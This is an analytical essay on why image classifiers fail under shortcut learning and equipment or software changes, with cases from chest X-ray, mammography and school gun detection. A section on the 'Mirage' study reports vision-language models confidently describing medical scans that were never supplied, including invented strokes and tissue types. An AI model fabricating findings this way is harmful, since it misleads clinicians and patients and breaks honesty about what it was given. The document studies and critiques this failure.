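The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did on its home test and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the classifier was using the shortcut. Base rates also caused trouble in a different way than in Avida, where the base rate differed between the test and the full space. Here it differed between two parts of the training data, which taught the classifier a cue that was useless in Indiana.

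With a threshold low enough to catch 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana, the classifier trained on all the images also flagged 77% of the other X-rays. Only 1.3% of its flags were correct, barely more than the 1.0% expected from flagging everyone.

### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many researchers built COVID-19 classifiers by taking positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so every difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier from 408 positive images, mostly figures in scientific publications, and the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. It did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

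The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this to check whether the published figures showed more obvious disease than ordinary patients have. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

Heat maps suggested that the classifiers were relying partly on the left-right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. In the negative image, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, enough to move a score from 0.001 to 0.999. In the positive image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these had as large an effect as the markers on the negative image,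 and none had as large an effect on the positive image.

This was only one pair of images, but it's the closest parallel in an ordinary scan to Avida's near-certain errors. It took one change rather than a hundred or so, and a technician might make that change without thinking.

*RoentMod* applies the same idea on a larger scale, using software that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. When the software added one disease, existing classifiers also raised their scores for others. A high score for pneumonia may therefore partly reflect signs of something else, though raising it isn't always a mistake, since some lung conditions often occur together.

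The COVID-19 classifiers had probably also learned some real signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make negative images look positive, it changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers. They also point out that testing at other hospitals can miss some shortcuts. A network can still recognize a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital, and if either is associated with COVID-19 there too, the shortcut will keep working.

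Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. The two findings are compatible because sharpness and contrast are only two possible cues, and DeGrave and colleagues took their negatives from a separate collection.

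### Signatures of individual machines

Using identical machines may not free hospitals from equipment cues. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four photoacoustic imaging machines of the same commercial model. Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off. Each machine left its own marks on the images, caused by things like broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in the laser.

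Two of the machines had supplied leg scans of 153 people with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries, and 142 healthy people. The team corrected the images for the marks they knew about, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the image. Recognizing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

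The researchers then varied how often sick patients came from one machine and healthy people from the other. A correlation of 0.25 between machine and diagnosis was enough to bias the disease classifier, and with a perfect correlation it relied entirely on the machine. With no correlation, it treated patients from both machines alike, even though its early layers still carried information about the machine. So the signature biases the classifier only if it predicts the diagnosis in the training data. That can easily happen by accident in a small study, or when a hospital scans its patients first and the healthy volunteers later, after a sensor has worn out.

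The two machines were different versions of the model, so identical machines might leave fainter signatures. Photoacoustic imaging datasets are also much smaller than chest X-ray datasets, which makes accidental correlations more likely.

### What happens at another hospital

Classifiers often lose a modest amount of accuracy in external validation, which means testing them on data from somewhere else. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 39 studies and 11,558 patients, in which classifiers had to tell glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that had spread there. Sensitivity fell from 88.9% in internal tests to 83.8% in external ones, and specificity fell from 83.0% to 80.7%. Both losses are much smaller than the collapse in Avida.

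Accuracy can also drop at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set ran almost a year further into the pandemic, though that may not be the only reason for the difference.

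Many classifiers are never tested this way. *Machine Learning Applications for Differentiation of Glioma from Brain Metastasis*, an earlier review of 29 studies, found that 25 had used data from a single centre and only two had done external validation. None of the classifiers had reached clinical practice by then.

Studies sometimes claim external validation without using independent data. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviewed classifiers built largely on the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the source of the beer study's X-rays. Five studies claimed external validation after setting aside one of the Initiative's own clinics, which followed the same imaging protocol as the rest. Nine studies, or 27%, used independent data, and eight of those used the same second dataset. The externally validated classifiers consistently had lower AUCs.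 The beer study showed how much a network could learn about beer from the Initiative's X-rays, so it would be unwise to trust an arthritis prediction tested only on the Initiative's data.

### Descriptions of scans that don't exist

All of these classifiers received an image. Many chatbots now run on vision-language models, which take images and a written question and produce a written answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models about images without attaching any. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates.

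The researchers then used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and they counted answers that did neither as mirages. They didn't require GPT-5 to confirm that an answer described an image, so the count may include a few answers that only avoided the question.

The team tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reports a total of 12 models. The models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

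The answers were often very specific. Asked about a nonexistent chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report that described no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a nonexistent brain scan. When the researchers asked what tissue was on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

To see which diagnoses came up most often, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five types of medical image, without supplying any images. The model reported diseases, including urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma, more often than normal findings. Live Science describes this as a general tendency of the models, but the researchers measured it only in Gemini 3 Pro. Their prompt also stated that there was one attachment, to imitate the information that software often adds automatically. The test therefore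 reproduced a realistic fault, in which a file gets lost on the way, and not a case where a person forgets to attach it.

### High marks without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard question sets about images and videos. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when given the questions without the images or videos. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them. Random guessing among five options would give 20%.

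The paper overstates its result when it says that, for every model and collection, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images provided. By its own figures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions, so images accounted for slightly more than half of its accuracy.

The team also trained a small language model that cannot process images. It learned from 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat all the large models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. These scores don't show that it could diagnose anyone, because it had learned which answers tend to be right for questions worded in a certain way. Similarly, one could do well on Zech and colleagues' pneumonia test by knowing only the hospital.

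The researchers propose cleaning such collections by removing every question that any of the models answers correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell to 15.4% on the rest. But the method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The 15.4% score is also below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wording of many remaining questions points to a wrong answer. The cleaned score therefore probably understates what the model can get from an image.

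### Why the words can be enough

The outcome resembles the high scores for SPOOF's near-black images, but the mechanism differs. A search selected the pixels that produced those scores, whereas no search is needed to get an answer from a vision-language model without an image, which has only the question to work from.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why ordinary training allows this. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best model that ignores images does worse than the best model overall by exactly the amount of information that images add about the answer once the question is known. If nearly every question about the type of fracture comes with an X-ray of the same common fracture, the image adds little information, so a model that ignores it does almost as well. More data of the same kind won't change that. The language part of the model also starts out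 well trained, which leaves the visual part with only a weak signal to learn from.

Other software can easily detect a missing image, but it's harder to tell when a model received the scan and did not use it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone can't reveal this, so its method compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. Similar answers are a warning sign but not proof, because a model that used the scan may reach the same conclusion that the question's wording suggests.

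The evidence on newer models doesn't settle whether they still invent images as often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, posted in October 2026, found that at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions across ten subject areas. The benefit of having the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. This suggests that the wording of many questions still contains strong clues to the answer, but a model can answer correctly while admitting that it has no image, so these results don't show how often models invent one. In August, SAIL Lab (2026) tested how much GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 relied on images. It used 500 especially hard questions and warns that its rates aren't representative, so they can't be compared directly with the 60% in *Mirage*.

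### Research models and products

The networks in the knee, pneumonia, COVID-19 and photoacoustic studies were all research models. Hill and his colleagues deliberately gave theirs an impossible task, and DeGrave and colleagues copied a data-collection method they already suspected was bad. These experiments show that shortcuts are easy to learn and hard to remove, but not how many hospital products depend on them. Products may have had more varied training data and more testing. Differences in equipment can still affect them, however. Google's system flagged scans at different rates on two models of mammography machine.

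*Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial product on stored X-rays from 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The product had an AUC of 0.923, a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66.0%, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. These results are encouraging, but they imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of pneumonia. If only 10% had them, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 24% of the flags would be correct. A high AUC also doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the pneumonia classifier with an AUC of 0.931 relied on one.

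The models in *Mirage* are products the public already uses, not dedicated scan readers. The researchers mostly tested them through developer interfaces. Mirages were less frequent in the ordinary chat apps, but rose to a similar rate when the researchers added a line saying there was an attachment. The finding therefore matters most for a hospital or company that automatically sends scans to a general-purpose model, where a file could go missing without anyone noticing. It applies much less to dedicated classifiers, which have no written question to answer from and can't give a score without pixel values.

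## Breast-screening software in London and Switzerland

Mammography offers better evidence about finished products than chest X-rays do. Several companies sell software that reads mammograms, and screening programmes record which women turn out to have cancer, so researchers can compare a product's flags with later diagnoses. The programmes also sometimes replace or upgrade their X-ray machines, so researchers can see how a change in the images affects a classifier.

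British services invite women for a mammogram every three years from about age 50 to 70. Two people read each woman's images, and if they disagree, an arbitration panel usually decides whether to recall her for further examination. Kelly and colleagues tested whether Google's software could replace the second reader.

### More cancers in the stored images

The researchers compared the software mainly with the first reader, because in four of the five services the second reader could see the first one's decision. By the end of the 39-month follow-up, 2,001 of the 115,973 women had a cancer diagnosis. The software had flagged 54.1% of these women and the first reader 43.7%. The software also flagged more women overall (6.5% against 5.5%). This amounted to about 1,200 more women than the first reader flagged, including about 200 more with cancer. The software's specificity was 94.3%, compared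 with 95.2% for the reader, which was within the five-percentage-point loss the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

Some of those 200 might not have been diagnosed earlier. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Of those it flagged, it marked the correct breast for 88.0% but the exact spot for only 58.1%. In the rest, it flagged the right woman but marked the wrong tissue, so a doctor following the mark might have found nothing.

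The software performed best relative to human readers when women were attending for the first time. It flagged 7.1% of these women, while the first reader flagged 11.8%. At later visits, a human reader can check whether a suspicious patch was there three years earlier, but the software analyses only the current images.

On this evidence the software was at least as good as a typical reader. But nearly all the mammograms were from 2015 and 2016.

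### Eight weeks in London

The silent trial in London ran from November 2023 to February 2024 at 12 sites belonging to two screening services. It covered 9,266 women, and the services detected cancer in 73 of them.

The team gave each service its own threshold, chosen from the older data to catch as many cancers as possible without creating too much work. The software was supposed to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. It flagged far more than that, and after about two weeks the team raised both thresholds.

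| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Original threshold:** women screened | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| Flagged by the software | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Flagged by the first reader | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| **Raised threshold:** women screened | 1,862 | 3,726 |
| Flagged by the software | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Flagged by the first reader | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The change brought service 1 just within the target, but at service 2 the software still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader. Kelly and colleagues report large swings from week to week, so two weeks of data may have been too little to set a threshold. They also had only recall rates to work from, since nobody yet knew which women had cancer.

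Raising the threshold was a sensible response because the software could still rank the images, with an AUC of 0.98, the same as on the old data. Suppose a change in the X-ray machines adds 10 points to every score. The order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but many more women cross a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold by 10 points restores exactly the old flags. A new threshold can always do this after a change that keeps the scores in order, even if the change stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

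If the change instead makes the software score tumours and healthy tissue similarly, the AUC falls, and adjusting the threshold cannot restore it. Lowering the threshold would catch more cancers but also flag many more healthy women. The software then needs retraining, or the service needs to stop using it on those images.

The AUC of 0.98 is good evidence that London had the first problem and not the second, but it would hardly have changed if the software had become worse at spotting the cancers that people miss. Nobody acted on the software's flags, and the follow-up lasted three months, so nearly all the cancers in the calculation were ones that human readers had caught.

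### Test images from machines no longer in use

Kelly and colleagues suggest three reasons for the jump in London: newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of women. More selective readers would widen the gap between the software and the readers, but they can't raise the software's own rate. A change in the number of cancers can't explain much either, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, and doubling that number would add less than a percentage point.

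That leaves the machines as the most likely cause, though the healthy women may also have differed from those of 2016. The software had flagged 10.9% on the newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, which is close to the first results from London. But only 4,692 of the stored mammograms came from that model, while 77,840, or two thirds of the collection, came from its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia.

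By the time of the London trial, the Lorad Selenia had practically disappeared from British screening. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports the settings of 498 British mammography machines, collected between January 2023 and February 2024, and none was a Lorad Selenia. Kelly and colleagues had therefore tested the software largely on images from a machine that it would not be used with.

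Researchers have to wait for a woman's next screening visit to know that her mammogram was normal, so a reliable collection is always several years old. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations, 45.8% of which came from a single software version of the Lorad Selenia.

Even machines of the same model can produce different images. Each of the seven models in the audit ran between two and seven software versions. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%, which changes how grainy the image looks. All five centres with Fujifilm machines processed their images differently, and one centre with a Siemens machine had settings that no other centre used. Mackenzie and colleagues did not test how much these differences affect a classifier, but they report that a service can't always reverse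 an update that causes problems.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The clearest case of an update causing trouble comes from NHS Grampian, the health service for the Aberdeen area. Researchers there ran a commercial product called Mia on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019, all taken on five Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1. At the manufacturer's standard threshold of about 0.11, it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well (the AUC was 0.95), but the threshold was wrong for these machines. The manufacturer had calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia, among other machines.

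The manufacturer then supplied a threshold of about 0.29 for the site, and a second problem appeared. During the three years, Mia's recall rate had suddenly jumped on four of the five machines, from between 8% and 13% of women a month to between 24% and 39%. The jumps happened on different dates, each matching the date of that machine's software upgrade. The fifth machine was not upgraded during the study. Mia itself had not changed, and the first reader's accuracy was about the same before and after. Mackenzie and colleagues write that the upgrade altered the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see.

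The four jumps happened on different dates, so a change in the women screened or in the season is unlikely to explain them. With a threshold of 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for those after it, the overall recall rate fell to 13.0%. Mia still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 86.1% for the first reader.

The false alarms had little in common with the near-certain errors in Avida. Most of the extra flags after the upgrade had scores between about 0.3 and 0.43, and a moderately higher threshold removed them. But no usable threshold would have excluded Gupta and Adami's false replicators, which scored above 0.9999.

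De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that when Aberdeen later used Mia on current patients, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its machines for the length of the study. The study ran for about seven months in 2023 and included 10,889 women. The manufacturer had recommended setting new thresholds first, but time and governance rules didn't allow it, so the team used thresholds derived from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues think the rise could be ordinary variation or the effect of another machine update before the study began. Mia helped to find 11 cancers that the usual readers had missed. These results come from a period of unusual stability, because a service can't pause changes to its machines indefinitely.

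### One threshold for three makes of machine

The software flagged too many women in London and Aberdeen. In eastern Switzerland, a different product missed cancers because it flagged too few of the women scanned on one make of machine.

The screening programme in the canton of St. Gallen uses machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms taken there in 2022 and 2023, which radiologists had already read without it. ProFound gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers worked out what would have happened if the programme had recalled every woman whose score was at or above a threshold.

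The median score was 3 on the Philips machine, compared with 10 on the Siemens and 8 on the GE. The women screened on each machine were similar, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors. Cancers that the radiologists had detected also scored lower on the Philips machine, with a median of 28, compared with 75 on the Siemens and 74 on the GE.

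The researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. In these data, a point of sensitivity represents about 1.3 women with cancer and a point of specificity about 225 healthy women, so a screening programme might well prefer another balance. The best single threshold for all three machines was 23. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each machine.

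| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers, including those found within a year | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| **Shared threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 82–96% | 48–81% | 70–99% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
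| Women flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 78–94% | 60–90% | 70–99% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the shared threshold, the software missed 16 of the 115 cancers that the radiologists had detected. Twelve of the 16 were on Philips mammograms, which made up only a quarter of the total. The radiologists had found 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips mammograms, so the tumours were visible to people.

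The recall rate would have given little warning. The software flagged 5.0% of women on the Philips machine, which looks excellent next to 23.5% on the Siemens. A check like London's, which tests whether the software flags many more women than the first reader, would probably have passed the Philips machine and failed the other two.

Separate thresholds helped on all three machines. Across the programme, the share of women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the number of cancers flagged rose by two. The software caught four more cancers on the Philips machine and two fewer on the Siemens, but on the Siemens it flagged little more than half as many women as before. But 12.7% is still twice the share that the radiologists had sent to a consensus conference, the Swiss counterpart of arbitration, so the programme would have had more mammograms to discuss.

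### What a new threshold could not repair

Even with a threshold specific to the Philips machine, the software missed eight of the 33 cancers that radiologists had detected on it, compared with four of 62 on the Siemens and two of 20 on the GE. Blum and colleagues conclude that the software still performed poorly on the Philips machine, and that a screening programme may have to stop using such software on certain machines. This would mean that the software's scores on Philips images were shifted and also less able to separate scans with cancer from scans without it.

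The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because at a threshold of 16 the software still flagged a smaller share of women on the Philips machine than on the others. A lower threshold would have caught more cancers, but the Youden index limits how many. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 169.1 points at 16, the highest sum for any threshold on that machine. Lowering the threshold until specificity fell to 87.6%, the Siemens figure, would therefore raise sensitivity to at most 81.5%. That is at most 28 of the 35 cancers, or 80%, against 87.8% on the Siemens. With so few cancers, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

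But the Siemens figure includes 12 of the study's 15 interval cancers, which are harder to spot, since radiologists had already passed over most of them. Among the cancers radiologists detected, the same calculation gives at most 26 of 33 on the Philips machine (79%), against 58 of 62 on the Siemens (94%). This gap is more worrying, because the software probably did tell cancer from healthy tissue less well on the Philips images, but it would take a larger study to be sure.

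The researchers set and tested the thresholds on the same data because the sample was too small to split. All three thresholds would probably do somewhat worse on new women, and the one for the GE machine is based on 21 cancers. The follow-up for interval cancers lasted only a year, which makes both the software and the radiologists look more sensitive than they would over the longer period used in Britain.

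The training data is a likely cause. According to an iCAD executive, the company trained the software on about six million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that too few of the images came from Philips machines, though they also mention differences in detectors, image processing and the positioning of the breast.

Swedish evidence suggests that Philips images are not inherently difficult for classifiers. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three other classifiers on mammograms from Philips and GE machines. All three separated cancers from healthy breasts better on the Philips images.

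They also measured the effect of setting the threshold on one make's images and using it on the other's. Thresholds from Philips images cut the number of cancers detected on GE images by 13% to 33%, depending on the classifier. Thresholds from GE images raised the number detected on Philips images by 11% to 33%, but also raised the false-positive rate by 63% to 442%. No other mismatch they tried, including those in age and breast density, worsened the results as much.

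The GE machines needed the lower threshold in Sweden, but the Philips machines needed it in St. Gallen. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different software and chose their thresholds in different ways. Together they rule out a simple correction for each make of machine, so a hospital has to test its own combination of software and machine.

Sometimes only the scale of a classifier's scores differs between machines. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compared one product's results on two makes of machine. With the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on one make and 81.8% on the other. The AUCs were 0.93 and 0.92, so the classifier seems to have ranked the women about equally well on both, although an AUC difference of up to about 0.07 could have gone unnoticed with the number of examinations available. A separate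 threshold for each make should remove most of the difference in sensitivity.

### When the classifier itself changes

Manufacturers also update the classifiers, which can change a woman's result even if her images stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. All came from one model of Siemens machine, so only the software differed. Both versions score each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer.

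| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancers detected at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Examinations scoring 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers scoring 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scoring 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |

The new version was better at recognizing the cancers that radiologists find. The share of all examinations with the top score hardly rose, so the software had become better at distinguishing these cancers from other examinations. Changing the old version's threshold could not have achieved this.

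After the update, 58 of the screen-detected cancers rose to a score of 10, but 11 others dropped from 10 to a lower score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Larsen and colleagues call it surprising that some screen-detected cancers scored lower after an update. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it, so the total changed by only one, although the update reversed the result for nearly a quarter of these women.

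This is a problem for any service that relies on a published trial, because the service may be running a newer version than the one tested. On these figures, replacing version 1.7 with 2.1 would be a good decision on average, but a service that checked only the average would not notice that the new version misses some cancers the old one caught.

### Low scores for real cancers

The Avida experiment provides no evidence about misses like those on the Philips machine. Gupta and Adami's search kept only the changes that raised the score, so it could find only false positives.

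One could search for misses by starting from a working replicator, changing one letter at a time, and keeping a change only if it lowered the score and the program still copied itself. Most replicators belong to a cluster that one can cross in single-letter steps, so the search could reach many other replicators. If it found working replicators with scores near 0, they would model the Swiss misses more closely than the false replicators do.

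Even then there would be a difference, because the Swiss cancers were ordinary tumours in women who had come for routine screening, and nobody had to search for them. A change of X-ray machine was enough to lower their scores. Few of those scores would have looked alarming or odd. A cancer that scored 10 on the Philips machine would have stood out among other Philips mammograms, three quarters of which scored 6 or less, but a radiologist used to the Siemens machine would have thought 10 was average. According to Blum and colleagues, neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that scores differed between machines.

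This harmed no patients, because the researchers ran the software on mammograms that radiologists had already read. If the software had decided alone, with a threshold of 23 on every machine, the 12 women whose cancers it missed on Philips mammograms would have received normal results.

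## Gun-detection cameras in Baltimore County schools

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run a gun-detection classifier on live footage from security cameras, and its alerts can bring armed police to a school. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old with a packet of Doritos as possibly holding a gun. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but police officers came anyway, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

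### From a camera frame to a police call

The classifier is part of Gun Detect, which the Virginia company Omnilert makes to analyse footage from a school's existing security cameras. It searches frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. When the software finds a possible gun, it estimates how likely a threat is, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). If the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the images and decide whether to forward them to the school district, with an enlarged picture and some video.

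The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other administrators also get the alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). So people at both the company and the district should look at an image before the police respond.

The district introduced the system in 2023 and had it running on more than 7,000 cameras across all 165 schools by the following spring. The state later put the number of cameras at 9,500. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) called the deployment the largest of its kind in the country. The three-year contract costs $2.6 million. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its technology.

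### Kenwood High School

Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends that evening, waiting for a ride home after football practice. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
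| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that colleagues had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal received the alert by text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. Zooming in on a phone can make someone miss the text about the cancellation. The principal told investigators that this text went unnoticed until a call with the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

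In November 2026 the four students sued. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot from the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the police. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes the lawsuit's account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon.

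The classifier's error and the failure to act on the cancellation need different remedies. The safety staff had corrected the error by 7:06, and if everyone had known that, Allen might never have heard about the alert. A better classifier would produce fewer false alerts, but the rest could still reach the police after being cancelled. The same could happen with an alert about a toy gun, even if the classifier had good reason to flag it.

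The police had more than one chance to find out that the alert was wrong. Ten of the 15 people who received it worked for the police department, and so did one of the three who cancelled it. But the responding officers had only a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds more certain than a software alert awaiting review.

Omnilert and the district both said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended. That fairly describes the district's review, since the software is supposed to flag suspicious objects and leave the decision to people, but it leaves out a mistake by Omnilert's own staff. Blake Mitchell, an Omnilert spokesman, told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring team had "verified" the image and forwarded it because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. The district's reviewers reached the opposite conclusion within two minutes. They also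 received a short video, which may have helped if Omnilert's team had judged a still image.

### The image and its score

Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from releasing the image, and people who have seen it disagree about what it looks like. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. He said the packet still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. In Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025), he describes holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

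The Inspector General's investigators described an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond the fingers, at an angle, near the hip or pocket. They concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the hand rather than to a crisp packet alone.

This makes it hard to call the image out-of-distribution. Students eat snacks outside schools every day, and a small object held at hip height resembles a pistol in many ways. Omnilert's developers probably anticipated such lookalikes, since the company markets its software as able to tell guns from phones and hand tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). But the sun had already set, and the training data may have contained few pictures taken in similar light. Nobody can settle the question without both the image and the training data.

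In *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law say that the system reported to the school a 90% probability of a gun on campus. If so, the error was fairly confident, but much less extreme than the errors in Avida, where false replicators scored above 0.9999. A higher threshold might have prevented the alert, though it might also have prevented alerts about real guns.

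The 90% probably wasn't a calibrated probability. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. If nine in ten objects with a score of 90% were guns in the wrong hands, at most about 1.1% of the forwarded alerts could have scored that high, because otherwise more than 1% would have required the police. This is possible, but it would make the Doritos packet one of the highest-scoring objects the district had ever received. More likely, the score measures how closely an object resembles a gun, on Omnilert's own scale. Anyone who read it as a probability would have thought a gun very likely, although the chance was below 1% judging by earlier alerts.

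### Very few guns among very many frames

Suppose that each camera produced one false alert a year, which would be an impressive record for a device that runs day and night. Across 7,000 cameras, this would come to about 19 false alerts a day. If the software examined one frame a second, it would have to be wrong only once in 31.5 million frames to do this well. (Consecutive frames look nearly the same, so they aren't really separate tests.)

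A camera network this large also picks out high-scoring images, even though nobody is searching for ones that fool the classifier. At one frame a second, 7,000 cameras would produce about 600 million frames a day, and Omnilert's staff look only at those that reach the threshold. So the false alarms will come from the harmless objects that score most like guns. Some of these will probably look like guns to people too, which makes them harder for reviewers to reject than random mistakes would be.

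The Inspector General's figures suggest that the software flags objects more often than once per camera per year. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects, and The Baltimore Banner writes that thousands of alerts still reached the district's staff. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, and these were the remaining 4%, the software must have flagged about 50,000 objects in two years. That is 68 a day, or between 2.6 and 3.6 per camera per year, depending on which camera count is right. After the company's filtering, two or three alerts a day reached the district.

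The students' lawsuit cites the same investigation to claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. As Matthews points out, the figures don't show this. Some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A police officer's own gun could also cause a correct alert that needs no police response.

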